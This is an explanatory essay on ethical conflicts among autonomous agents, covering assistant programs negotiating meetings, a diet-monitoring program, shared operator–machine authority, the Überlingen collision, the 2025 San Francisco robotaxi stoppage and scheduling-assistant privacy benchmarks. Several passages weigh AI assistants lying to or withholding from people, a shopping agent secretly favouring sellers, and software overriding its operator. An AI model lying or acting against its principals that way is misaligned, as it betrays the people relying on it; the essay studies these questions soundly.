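In a case discussed by Belloni and colleagues, three people's assistant programs are arranging a meeting. User A has told his program that he is unavailable at a certain time, and that it may give the reason to B but not to C. A has a claim to privacy, B and C have a claim to an honest answer, and all three would benefit from agreeing on a time. A's program can refuse to give C a reason, give a false one, or give the true one against A's instructions. It cannot reliably predict how C will react to a refusal. Belloni and colleagues ask whether the program may lie, and leave the question open.

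The 2017 report by Boissier and colleagues continues the story. Agent C proposes time slot X, when agent A plans to be at the gym. A tells B and C that it has a class, so C proposes slot Y instead. A then tells B the truth. Slot Y does not suit B, who can either accept it anyway or get slot X back by telling C about the gym, which would betray A's privacy. In the ending the report follows, B tells C. A's lie solved A's problem, but the lie and the confession together created a conflict for B, which an analysis of A's choice alone would miss.

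### The benevolent monitoring agent

A program monitors what a diabetic patient eats and reports it to a remote physician, who can then give advice. The patient wants to eat some sweets and tells the program so. He can claim the right to behave as he likes, which Belloni and colleagues describe as his dignity, while the physician can claim a full report because the program exists to provide one. The program lacks information about what the physician will do with the report and whether this is a single lapse. It can report the sweets, hide them, or hide them and warn the patient.

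The 2017 report also contains a Petri net of this case. The table shows what happens to each of its three values after the patient eats the sweets.

| Program's decision | Patient's autonomy | Patient's health | Rule against lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Kept | Betrayed | Betrayed |
| Warn only the patient | Betrayed | Kept | Betrayed |
| Tell only the physician | Kept | Kept | Kept |

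When the program tells the physician, it does not interfere with the patient, and the physician may decide to do nothing. But the patient does not know about the report, so the program has lied to him by omission, as Boissier and colleagues point out. They ask whether the rule against lying should protect the patient as well as the physician. The program faces a dilemma if it should, because every option is then wrong in some way, but otherwise telling the physician is an easy choice.

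A second model in the same report represents the program's reasons as arguments that attack or support one another. The program looks for "stable" sets of arguments, which contain no internal conflict and defeat every argument outside the set. The model is built so that honesty always matters, but privacy matters only while the patient is not endangering his health. If the patient has eaten sweets and asks for secrecy, the only stable set requires the program to inform the physician and not to promise secrecy. If he asks for secrecy without having eaten any, there are three stable sets: the program may promise secrecy and stay silent, report him and promise nothing, or do neither.

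Boissier and colleagues call this second situation a moral dilemma. Oddly, the dilemma arises when the patient has done nothing risky and disappears when he has. This is largely because of the stipulation about privacy, which a patient might well reject. They offer the model only as a proof of concept and accept that others could set it up differently.

### Peer-to-peer, trading and medical-card agents

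The roadmap added three software agents to the original cases. The "dubious peer-to-peer agent" works for a member of a file-sharing network. Such agents profile users to find the best connections, so a user's wish for privacy conflicts with good service for everyone. An agent can also raise its user's reputation by automatically sharing the most popular files, some of which are pornographic or under copyright. Boissier and colleagues describe both problems as clashes between individual and common welfare. However, common welfare means good service in the first problem and the network's legal and moral compliance in the second. Sharing a copyrighted film could improve service while undermining compliance.

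In the "virtuous trading agent" case study, an agent makes high-frequency trades for a fund that wants to follow an ethical code, for example by buying only ethical products. Trading agents can act too fast for the existing legal framework, and uncooperative countries make it impossible to trace every transaction. The fund's investors may therefore have trouble checking that the agent follows the code.

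The "deontological medical agent" runs on a healthcare card that holds records of a patient's treatment and medicines. The agent should refuse access to a physician who works for the patient's employer or insurer, but in an emergency any physician should be able to read the card. Someone therefore has to define an emergency in terms that a program can check.

### Six features of the cases

From the four original cases, Belloni and colleagues derived three system features, which are properties of a system that may lead to ethical conflict:

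- at least one human being takes part and is likely to lose their autonomy;
- several autonomous agents, artificial or human, take part without any central control;
- responsibility is at stake.

They also derived three decision features, which describe the choice that an agent faces:

- common welfare is at stake, so the agent needs criteria that go beyond individual interests;
- the situation exceeds the agent's own model;
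- the agent has to consider self-censorship, lies or other acts that would normally violate a norm or an ethical principle.

The table sets the cases against these features. Entries in italics are connections that the project's publications do not make explicitly.

| Feature | Vehicle | Aircraft | Personal assistant | Monitoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human may lose autonomy | A road user may die | The operator may lose authority | The program may go against the group | The program may go against the patient's wishes |
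| Several agents, no central control | Each car's software decides alone | Operator and software both decide | Three programs negotiate | Patient, program and physician each decide |
| Responsibility is at stake | Changing lanes may create responsibility for an accident | Someone must answer for the choice of site | *Someone must answer for a lie* | Silence may create responsibility for harm to health |
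| Common welfare is at stake | *Total harm in both lanes* | *Total harm at both sites* | An agreed meeting time | *Physicians' trust in such reports* |
| Situation exceeds the model | The software cannot compare the accidents | The software cannot compare the crashes | *The program cannot predict C's reaction* | *The program cannot measure a loss of dignity* |
| Normally forbidden acts | Breaking the highway code | *Overriding the operator* | Lying to C | Lying to the physician |

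The features fit the cases unevenly. "Autonomy" has to cover a death on the road, an operator's loss of authority and a patient's thwarted wish. In the personal assistant case, Belloni and colleagues mention only the risk of going against the community, which does not obviously deprive anyone of autonomy. The absence of central control fits the aircraft case badly, because an operator who can overrule the software at any time is a central controller of that aircraft.

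Belloni and colleagues base the decision feature about the agent's model on the two vehicles, and the feature about lies on the two programs that handle personal information. The italic entries show that both features can be interpreted loosely enough to fit all four cases. Interpreted that loosely, they could probably fit many harmless situations too.

### How the list changed

The list went through three versions in less than a year. *Towards a framework to deal with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2014) required only that several autonomous agents take part. The January 2015 version added the absence of central control and mentioned heterogeneity as a further feature. The list in the roadmap that Boissier and colleagues published in May 2015 included neither.

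The roadmap does not explain why it removes central control, but the aircraft case suggests a good reason. The car case would pose an ethical conflict even with central control. A dispatcher that controlled every vehicle on the road except the faulty one could order the approaching cars to move aside, but if they had no room, the dispatcher would face the same choice as the driverless car. Decentralisation makes some conflicts more likely and harder to settle, but they can be ethical conflicts without it.

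The roadmap made two other substantial changes. The human being was likely to lose "privacy or dignity" instead of autonomy. This fits the file-sharing and medical-card agents better than the car, for which the roadmap's example is still the risk of killing someone. "Self-censorship or lies" became "norm violations or norm adoptions". The new wording clearly covers a car that breaks the highway code. "Adoptions" presumably covers agents that take on stricter rules than their system requires, such as a trading agent that buys only ethical products.

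The roadmap's formal definition of ethical conflict includes the revised features. Under this definition, several autonomous agents in one system can be responsible for depriving at least one human being of privacy or dignity. Agents can manage such a situation by interpreting it beyond their individual models, using criteria beyond the individual scope, and acting in ways that would normally violate norms or ethical principles. The decision features in the list help to identify a conflict, but in the definition they are ways of dealing with one.

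The definition also omits any clash between the agents, so it covers even two shops' programs that agree to pool their customers' private data.

### False dilemmas

Boissier and colleagues argue in the roadmap that when an autonomous agent seems stuck between two bad options, as in several of these cases, the dilemma is a false one for the agent, because it always decides using a model and a criterion for choosing. If a car's criterion is to minimise deaths, and its model predicts five deaths on one path and one on the other, it takes the path with one death.

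In constructed case studies, the true dilemma arises from what the model and the criterion leave out. The model cannot identify some situations. For example, machines struggle to tell civilians from soldiers on a battlefield, or to assess how much a patient is suffering. The criterion can also rate two options as equal when an observer would not. Suppose a trading agent adds profit to an ethical score. An investment with a profit of 10 and a score of 2 then ties with one that has a profit of 2 and a score of 10 (invented numbers), although few ethical investors would be indifferent between them.

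Responsibility is another source of true dilemmas. An agent is often not responsible for the consequences if it does what the law or its contract requires, but becomes responsible if it does something else. The car is not at fault if it stays in its lane, and the monitoring program keeps its contract if it reports the sweets. Boissier and colleagues ask whether an agent may break such commitments, and who would be responsible if it did.

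Two models in the 2017 report show that the choices made in building a model can determine whether an agent faces a dilemma. Both use versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one version, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a man off a bridge. In the other, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. Doing nothing betrayed the value "minimise casualties" in both versions. Boissier and colleagues applied the rule "thou shalt not kill" to acts and not to their consequences, so pushing the man betrayed the rule. Operating the switch betrayed no value, even though someone died as a result, so the agent faced no dilemma in that version. They note that if they had counted consequences, operating the switch would also have betrayed the rule, and every option would then have betrayed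 something.

The argument about false dilemmas is right to focus on the designers rather than the machine, but "always" is too strong. An expected-cost calculation can end in a tie, and the argument-based model of the monitoring program ended with three acceptable answers. Designers can still make a program pick the first option on its list, but that choice would not be based on any value or ethical principle.

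The argument also depends on what counts as a dilemma. If a dilemma is a choice in which every option violates something that matters, being able to choose, even by tossing a coin, does not remove it. The argument works better with the 2017 report's narrower definition, in which a dilemma is a choice for which an ethical principle cannot indicate the best option.

### What the choice of cases leaves untested

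The ETHICAA team chose its own cases, and every one contains a conflict, so they cannot show that the six features separate situations with ethical conflict from situations without it. In the meeting case, for example, if user A did not mind who knew about the gym, three programs would still negotiate without central control and an agreement would still serve the common welfare. The ethical conflict would disappear, however, because it depended on A's instruction to keep the reason from C.

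Constructed cases suit this kind of test because their author can change one detail and hold everything else fixed. They can also show that a type of conflict is possible, or refute a claim that all conflicts share some property, but they cannot show how often a conflict occurs or whether a list of features is complete. Belloni and colleagues called their own list "still partial". In 2014, they had planned to refine it with further cases, "highlighting how they fit with our features". Looking for cases that did not fit would have tested the list more rigorously.

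The lack of cases without conflict also weakens the 2014 paper's proposed measure of a program's "reasoning power", which is the proportion of known conflicts that the program detects. A program that reported a conflict in every situation would score 100%, and the test would not reveal its false alarms.

The vehicle case is also a weak example of conflict among agents because only the driverless car faces an ethical dilemma. The faulty car simply arrives, and the approaching drivers matter only as people the driverless car might hit. To make this a conflict among agents, the author would have to give the other drivers choices that affect the outcome.

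### A dog on the road

AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a case in which a dog runs in front of an autonomous car on a quiet suburban road. The car brakes hard and has a fraction of a second to choose among three options. It can swerve into the other lane, where an oncoming autonomous car might make room; steer into the roadside barrier; or continue straight on and injure the dog. By assumption, the first two options risk only material damage.

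On that stipulation, no human has to lose autonomy, privacy or dignity, so the case lacks ETHICAA's first system feature in either version. It has the other five on a generous reading. Two cars decide without central control, and leaving the lane could make someone responsible for the damage. Common welfare is at stake if the dog counts among those affected. It is uncertain whether the other car will make room, and crossing into the opposite lane is normally forbidden.

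A defender of the feature could fairly object that swerving towards an oncoming car also endangers people. But if both vehicles are empty delivery vans, no person is at risk, and it still seems wrong to injure an animal to save a bumper. The roadmap's definition excludes this case because it requires harm to a human being. The case is a weaker objection to the list of features, which names only properties that may lead to conflict, but a designer who used the list as a checklist could overlook animals.

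The oncoming car's freedom to act also changes the kind of conflict. The case rests on Damm and colleagues' model, which Rakow and colleagues use to separate actual conflicts from merely believed ones. If the oncoming car has room to move over, the conflict is only believed, because both cars can pass and the dog can escape unhurt. The first car faces a dilemma only because it does not know this, and a timely message would end it. If the road is too narrow, the conflict is actual, and the car must choose between damage and the dog. ETHICAA's vehicle case cannot represent this difference, because its approaching drivers have no choices.

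The dog has interests but cannot negotiate for them. Rakow and colleagues suggest representing such interests by treating an agent's moral and social obligations as the goals of a second, imaginary agent, E. A car whose goal is to avoid damage is then in conflict with an E whose goal is to protect the dog. Unlike another road user, E cannot obstruct the car, so the car can always ignore it. They leave open how often a car may do so before people should regard it as misaligned. As an approximation, they suggest setting minimum frequencies, for example that a car should put the environment before efficient driving for more than half of the distance it travels. Minimum frequencies make sense for emissions, which add up over a journey, but less so for protecting dogs, because having spared some dogs does not excuse hitting another.

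Rakow and colleagues also propose a way to find cases without inventing each one by hand. Designers begin with cautious assumptions about people's values and model the goals, beliefs and actions of typical road users. A computer then searches the model's possible situations for conflicts. The designers discuss the results with the people affected, correct the model and repeat the search. In a scenario where a car overtakes a cyclist, for instance, varying the light and the road surface might reveal that spray and noise matter as well as distance. Such a search would also cover situations without conflict, so it could supply the comparison that ETHICAA's cases lack.

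The paper reports no trial of this procedure. A search cannot find conflicts over anything left out of the model, so the authors also want road users to be able to report bad experiences once the cars are in service. Even then, if a car had recorded only speed and distance, engineers might not be able to work out that spray had frightened a cyclist.

Rakow and colleagues expect classical moral dilemmas to be rare in everyday traffic and trade-offs between values to be common. Their example is a truck that slows down while another overtakes it. No rule requires this, and the slower truck has a delivery to make on time, but slowing down helps the traffic behind flow more smoothly. A designer could find a solution to ETHICAA's vehicle case that everyone accepts and still not know how often the truck should slow down.

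## What happens when operators and machines share authority?

ETHICAA's aircraft case left open whether the operator may take authority back from the software. Designers of real systems have to settle such questions in advance. Boissier and colleagues argue that when several agents could control a resource that only one can use at a time, somebody must define what happens if one agent holds it and another requests it. If the rule is unclear, two reasonable decisions can together cause an accident. Even a clear rule may not help an operator who has not noticed that the machine is now in charge.

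### Who may change the machine's autonomy

The roadmap by Boissier and colleagues distinguishes three arrangements by who can raise or lower the machine's autonomy. Under adaptive autonomy, only the machine can change it. The machine takes authority from the operator when well-defined criteria are met, and the operator gets it back only at the machine's request. Under adjustable autonomy, only the operator can change the machine's autonomy, at any time and without having to state a reason. Under mixed initiative, either can change the machine's autonomy over some functions in a given situation.

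With adaptive autonomy, a delivery drone's software might land it once the wind passes 40 kilometres an hour, and the pilot could not cancel the landing. With adjustable autonomy, the pilot could cancel it, perhaps because the parcel contains insulin. With mixed initiative, the software could start the landing and the pilot could stop it, but the designer would still have to specify whose decision takes precedence.

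Adaptive autonomy is easier for outsiders to check because its criteria are written down, but the pilot cannot correct a criterion that turns out to be wrong in a particular situation. Adjustable autonomy allows the correction, but it also lets an operator act on a private motive, such as the wish to spare relatives in the aircraft case, without anyone else knowing.

Gros, Tessier and Pichevin favour keeping people in control of armed robots' goals (in *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Rights and Duties of Autonomous Agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and Tessier, 2012). They describe a robot's autonomy as one of means, not ends, and think full autonomy is probably inappropriate on a battlefield, since control over the robots' goals is a main reason for using them. This leaves open how to divide control of the means between operator and machine. For example, an officer may choose the target area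 while the software steers, but their choices can still conflict over a particular turn.

### Four authority relations

The roadmap lists four ways two agents can share a resource, taken from work by Mercier and others. The four ways differ in who has access to the resource and who may pre-empt, meaning take it while the other agent is using it.

| Relation | Who has access | Who may pre-empt | What can go wrong |
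|---|---|---|---|
| Sole access | One agent | Nobody | The other agent cannot step in if the first one fails |
| Cooperative sharing | Both | Neither | Each may wait for the other indefinitely |
| Exclusionary sharing | Both | One | The weaker agent may lose control halfway through a task |
| Pre-emptive sharing | Both | Both | Control may pass back and forth |

Under cooperative sharing, an agent waits until the resource is free. This works until each agent holds something the other needs. If an operator has the steering and is waiting for the brakes, while the software has the brakes and is waiting for the steering, neither will proceed. Boissier and colleagues therefore want agents to have a mechanism for releasing resources under both cooperative and exclusionary sharing.

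Pre-emptive sharing avoids the waiting but makes authority oscillation possible. Suppose a rescue drone is hovering over an injured climber. Its software turns it towards base when the battery falls below 30%, but the operator wants to keep the climber in view, so they take over and turn the drone back. The battery is still below 30%, so the software takes over again, and the cycle repeats. Each reversal uses charge, and eventually the drone can neither reach base nor stay with the climber. Following either plan throughout would have been better.

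The oscillation can occur only if each party can take control from the other and doing so leaves the other's reason for intervening in place. If the operator could swap in a fresh battery, the software would have no reason to intervene a second time. The roadmap's remedy is a rule that limits mutual interruptions, for example that whoever has just taken control keeps it for two minutes.

An authority relation can also change over time. For example, the operator might have the right to pre-empt until the battery falls to 20%, after which only the software would have it. This would end the oscillation while the drone could still get home, but the operator would have to notice the change.

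### An operator whose robot turns back

Dehais, Causse and colleagues studied a takeover of this kind in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (2012). Volunteers supervised an unmanned ground vehicle and had to identify a target with it. During the task, the vehicle's battery ran low and an automatic safety procedure began to drive it back to base. This directly contradicted the operator's goal, which was still to inspect the target.

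The display showed both the low battery and the change of mode, but most volunteers kept trying to identify the target instead of finding out why the vehicle was leaving. Their heart rates rose, and their eyes stayed on the part of the display about the target, a narrowing of attention that psychologists call attentional tunnelling.

The rule about authority clearly gave the safety procedure priority here, but it did not settle the conflict because the operators did not realise it was in force. The pilots in the autopilot study had similarly missed mode changes. The ground vehicle study also shows that a conflict can itself make the explanation harder to see, because operators struggling with a machine concentrate most on the task it is interrupting. A laboratory task with a robot and no lives at stake cannot establish how trained crews, who would have practised for a low battery, would behave.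 The result still gives designers a reason not to rely on adding another warning light.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing with a crew of two were flying on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects other aircraft by their transponders. When two of these systems detect a risk of collision, they coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The aircraft collided near Überlingen, and all 71 people on board died.

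The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation published its report in 2004. It reconstructs the last minute as follows.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
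| 13 | The Boeing crew report that they are descending on a TCAS instruction |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, and was handling a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance work had switched off the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict and disrupted his telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens but could not reach him by phone. TCAS sent nothing to his display, so he did not know that it had told the Tupolev crew to do the opposite of what he had instructed. Once the crew acknowledged his instruction, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to the late arrival.

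The controller had ordered the Tupolev crew to descend, while TCAS instructed them to climb. The copilot pointed this out, but the crew continued to descend. The Boeing crew had no instruction from the controller and obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

All the parties had the same goal. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have passed each other safely. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended, as the controller intended, they would probably also have missed each other, although he had acted too late to guarantee the required separation. They collided because the Boeing crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev crew followed the controller. Regan's Whiff and Poof were in a similar position, except that the Tupolev crew also had conflicting instructions from two authorities.

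The investigators named the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending and the controller's late intervention as immediate causes. The systemic causes included rules on TCAS that were incomplete, differed between authorities and were partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual treated TCAS as an additional aid, less important than keeping a lookout and following the controller's instructions. Obeying the controller was therefore defensible for a crew trained on that manual, as was the Boeing crew's decision to obey TCAS.

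In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the TCAS instruction. A controller who hears that a crew is following TCAS must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew report that the conflict is over. A later version of TCAS is better at reversing its instructions when one of the two aircraft is not following them.

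The amended rule replaced two competing authorities with an exclusionary relation, in which TCAS can override the controller for a few seconds but never the reverse. The rule works even if TCAS is no better than a controller in general, because the two TCAS units have already coordinated a joint plan, and a controller who does not know that plan can easily disrupt it.

### A thousand questions at once

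At Überlingen the machines and the controller gave too many instructions, whereas the robotaxis that blocked streets in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 were waiting for an answer. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs the taxis, designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. In some cases a car first sends a request to a remote assistant, a person in an operations centre, to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

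The arrangement resembles adaptive autonomy, since the car's software decides when a person should take part. It is a sensible precaution for one car at one junction, because crossing wrongly could kill somebody and waiting usually takes a few seconds. But a power cut can prompt hundreds of cars to request human input in the same hour.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can stop most of a fleet. Suppose 20 assistants each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, 500 cars that each ask once an hour send about 8 requests a minute, and waits are short. In a blackout, each car might drive for only five minutes between requests. If all 500 kept moving, they would send 100 requests a minute, far more than the assistants could answer. Cars would queue until only 200 were moving, which is enough to send 40 requests a minute. The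 other 300 would be stopped in the road, each for about seven and a half minutes at a time. Doubling the number of assistants would still leave 100 cars stopped.

The calculation also shows why the average day is a misleading guide to staffing. Requests for help tend to be spread out when their causes are unrelated, but cars that run the same software and meet the same blackout all request help at once. The real situation can be worse than the example, since stationary cars cause congestion, which creates more situations that may be hard for a car to judge.

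Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service, that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars handled the first hours of the outage without notable problems, but at about 5 p.m. the requests began to rise well above their usual volume, and answers took longer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these, the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it.

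These figures reflect more than the effect of the backlog. Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include cars held up by ordinary congestion or by other drivers. The figure also counts stops rather than cars, a distinction that SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, overlooks when it describes over 1,500 robotaxis as stalled. Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stop had occurred at a dark signal, most crossings would have gone smoothly, though a single stopped car can block a street.

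*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stationary Waymo car blocked public transport. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the company had suspended the service, so an order to stop taking passengers did not by itself clear the streets.

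In one incident, an ambulance set out at 5.14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the company's hotline for emergency workers at 5.28 p.m. and again at 5.55 p.m. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Across the city, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening, totalling two hours and 36 minutes. The backlog delayed these calls too, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

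The stoppage became an ethical conflict when the car blocked the ambulance. The car's caution protected its passengers and the cross traffic, but it conflicted with the patient's claim to prompt help. Cooperative sharing of authority also allows this kind of deadlock. The ambulance crew were waiting for the car, the car could not proceed without help, and the crew had no immediate right to take control. According to SFMTA, firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's microphone, and may drive the car away only if the company cannot move it remotely and releases it to them. Release therefore depended on the company, whose staff could not keep up at the time.

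It is unclear how much of the disruption the backlog caused. The city says that its records were not designed to measure this, that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unreported. The backlog cannot explain at least one obstruction, because firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2.20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car more than two and a half hours before requests surged.

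Waymo's representative told regulators in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The number is small compared with 1,593, but each delay to an ambulance still matters to the patient inside. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful because testing a single car at a single dark junction would have revealed nothing wrong. Predicting the stoppage would have required knowing how many people were available to respond to how many cars. Waymo declined to disclose that ratio at a city hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA.

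### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should let it react sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. Staff can then make one decision about the whole region instead of judging each junction separately. In the invented example, halving the number of requests would help about as much as doubling the staff and cost far less.

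California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, issued new rules on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes them. From 1 July, companies must staff their emergency line so that someone who knows the car's situation answers within 30 seconds. They must also report when a car is stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. The report must say whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. The department can now reduce the size of a company's fleet in an area, whereas previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit. It had published a first draft of the rules in August 2024, before the blackout, so they are not simply a response to it.

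Neither of the Public Utilities Commission's 2026 documents on the subject makes a finding about what caused the stoppage. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that the commission's staff asked Waymo in May how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and approved an expansion of the service in August. San Diego's transit operator had objected, citing the San Francisco outage as a sign that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The staff replied that the Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for the cars' safe operation on public roads. Commissioner Baker's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026) does not mention the outage in its findings of fact. San Francisco had asked for emergency plans that companies would test with the city and expand as their fleets grew.

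### A fixed priority or a judgement each time

The rule adopted after Überlingen fixes the priority in advance, so each crew can predict what the other will do without communicating, which matters when they have 36 seconds. However, any such rule also applies when the instruction it favours is wrong. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder, so a crew following its instructions could in principle climb towards a third aircraft that only the controller can see. The exception for manoeuvres that would endanger the aircraft makes the rule less strict, but it also brings back some of the judgement that the rule was meant to remove.

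Two fixed rules can also contradict each other. Gros, Tessier and Pichevin imagine a soldier with orders not to hurt any civilian and to neutralise any armed person, who then meets an armed civilian. Ranking one order above the other would tell him what to do, but either ranking will sometimes be wrong. They hold that resolving such a conflict takes creativity, the ability to find an alternative that the rules do not offer. For instance, he might persuade the civilian to put the weapon down.

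Judging each case separately leaves room for such alternatives, but it requires someone who is available and has enough time and information. The Tupolev crew had to choose between two authorities in seconds and did not know what the Boeing crew had been told. In San Francisco the decisions were less urgent and probably simple, but there were too many of them. Hiring better assistants would not have prevented the delay, which came before anyone had looked at the junction.

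The time available and the frequency of conflicts are therefore a better guide to the choice than whether people or machines judge better on average. A fixed priority suits conflicts that must be resolved in seconds, provided that all the parties know the same rule. Case-by-case judgement suits rare, slow conflicts, such as whether a drone should stay with an injured climber. For frequent conflicts with a common cause, Waymo's regional marking is a reasonable compromise because a person makes one judgement for many cars, although one mistake then affects every car in the district. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where a car that treated the dark signal as a four-way stop would have been following the wrong rule.

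## What happens when agents act for people whose interests differ?

Agents that act for different people often lack a common goal like the one at Überlingen, where everyone involved wanted the two aircraft to miss each other. A buyer's program looks for a low price and a seller's program for a high one, and each would fail its principal if it conceded too easily. An agent is loyal if it puts its principal's interests ahead of everyone else's, including those of the company that made it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) treats loyalty as a principle of agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf. Its example of disloyalty is a shopping agent that has secret instructions to favour certain sellers and so keeps cheaper offers from the user.

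Other people also have claims on the agent. They can expect it not to deceive them, burden them unfairly or help its principal harm them. These claims can conflict with the agent's loyalty to its principal, even in a task as simple as arranging a meeting.

### Disclosing, withholding and lying

Suppose Nadia, Omar and Priya have to meet on Tuesday, at either 10 a.m. or 2 p.m. Each has an assistant program that can read only its own user's calendar. Priya is free at both times. Nadia has a hospital appointment at 10, and if she moves it she will wait weeks for another. Omar has a haircut at 2. On an invented scale, moving the appointment would cause Nadia 10 units of inconvenience and moving the haircut would cause Omar 3, so the group should meet at 2. But Nadia does not want her colleagues to know about her hospital appointment.

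| What Nadia's assistant tells the others | Likely time | Effect on Nadia | Effect on Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has a hospital appointment at 10 | 2 p.m. | She loses her privacy | He gives way for a reason he can judge |
| Her 10 a.m. commitment is very hard to move | 2 p.m. | She keeps the reason private | He has to take the claim on trust |
| She prefers 2 p.m. | Either | She may lose the appointment | He cannot tell that her cost is higher than his |
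| She has a flight at 10 (a lie) | 2 p.m. | She keeps her secret unless someone finds out | He gives way for a false reason |

The second message looks best because it reveals how much the user would lose without revealing why. *MNC* (2026), a proposal for limiting what agents reveal to one another, makes a similar point about scheduling. The assistants have their users' reasons for being busy, but the coordinator needs only one feasible time. That is enough when everyone is free at the same hour. When somebody has to give something up, the others also need to know how much each person would lose. In *MNC*, the application or its policy authority, not the receiving agent, decides what an agent may disclose. Three assistants from three makers may therefore have three different disclosure policies.

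The lie produces the same meeting time as the truth here, but it would have worked equally well if Nadia had only wanted to sleep late. Omar would then have given up 3 units to save her 1. If assistants commonly lied like this, nobody would have reason to believe a claim about how inconvenient a time was, and a user with a real hospital appointment could protect it only by disclosing it. The harm would extend to everyone who depends on such messages, beyond the one colleague affected by the lying personal assistant in ETHICAA's example.

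### The Electric Elves

A research group met these problems in its own office long before language models could negotiate. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) describes a team of almost a dozen software assistants that ran continuously for seven months. Each assistant represented one person and helped with their daily activities at work. The article is subtitled "What went wrong and why", and its lessons concern privacy, social norms in the office and how much assistants should decide for themselves.

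The meeting example shows why privacy and delegation are hard to separate. If Nadia's elf asks her before it answers each message, she controls what it reveals, but Omar and Priya have to wait whenever she is busy. If it answers alone, it may reveal the hospital appointment or agree to move it. The elf can make either mistake just by misjudging what Nadia would have wanted, even if no agent is hostile and the negotiation works correctly. Her colleagues may already have acted on its answer by the time she sees it.

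Four of the article's six authors had earlier helped develop a measure of privacy loss called Valuations of Possible States. An observer starts with a 50% belief that each slot in someone's calendar is taken. The privacy loss is the total amount by which the negotiation changes these beliefs. If Omar's assistant becomes certain about four of Nadia's slots, each belief changes by 0.5 and she loses 2 units of privacy.

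### What scheduling agents reveal

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses that measure to test current language models as scheduling assistants. Five agents, each with a private calendar of 16 slots, had to arrange five three-participant meetings, one after another. Most slots already held errands or fixed commitments. In half of the 90 tasks, some errands were more trouble to move than others, as with Nadia's and Omar's.

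Simple programs without language models show the range of possible results. In the tasks with varied costs, one program sent every participant's full costs to the meeting's initiator. It scheduled all the meetings, with a privacy loss of 12.4 units. Another program was set to reveal as little as possible. It lost no privacy but scheduled only 49% of the meetings. The seven language models scheduled between 77% and 84%. None revealed the private reason for an errand, although their calendars contained labels such as an intake session at an eating disorder clinic. Their instructions were to keep such details from outsiders and to describe costs only in general terms.

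GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its user's costs or constraints 6.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the other models. Its privacy loss was among the lowest, but its division of burdens was the most uneven. Its own users' unnecessary costs averaged 1.49 units, while no other model's users averaged more than 0.59, because teammates who do not know that an errand is expensive for a user have no reason to spare the user that errand. Llama 4 Maverick had both the lowest privacy loss and the fairest division, so protecting privacy did not require an unfair division. Zou and colleagues conclude that the kind of information an agent withholds matters. They assume that agents report truthfully, so they did not test assistants that lie.

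An assistant can also fail its user without revealing anything improper. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested four models on scheduling and on buying goods for a user. The models completed nearly all the tasks but often got the user a substantially worse deal than they could have. A user who sees only that the meeting is booked or the goods have arrived would not notice the loss.

### When the secret matters to the bargain

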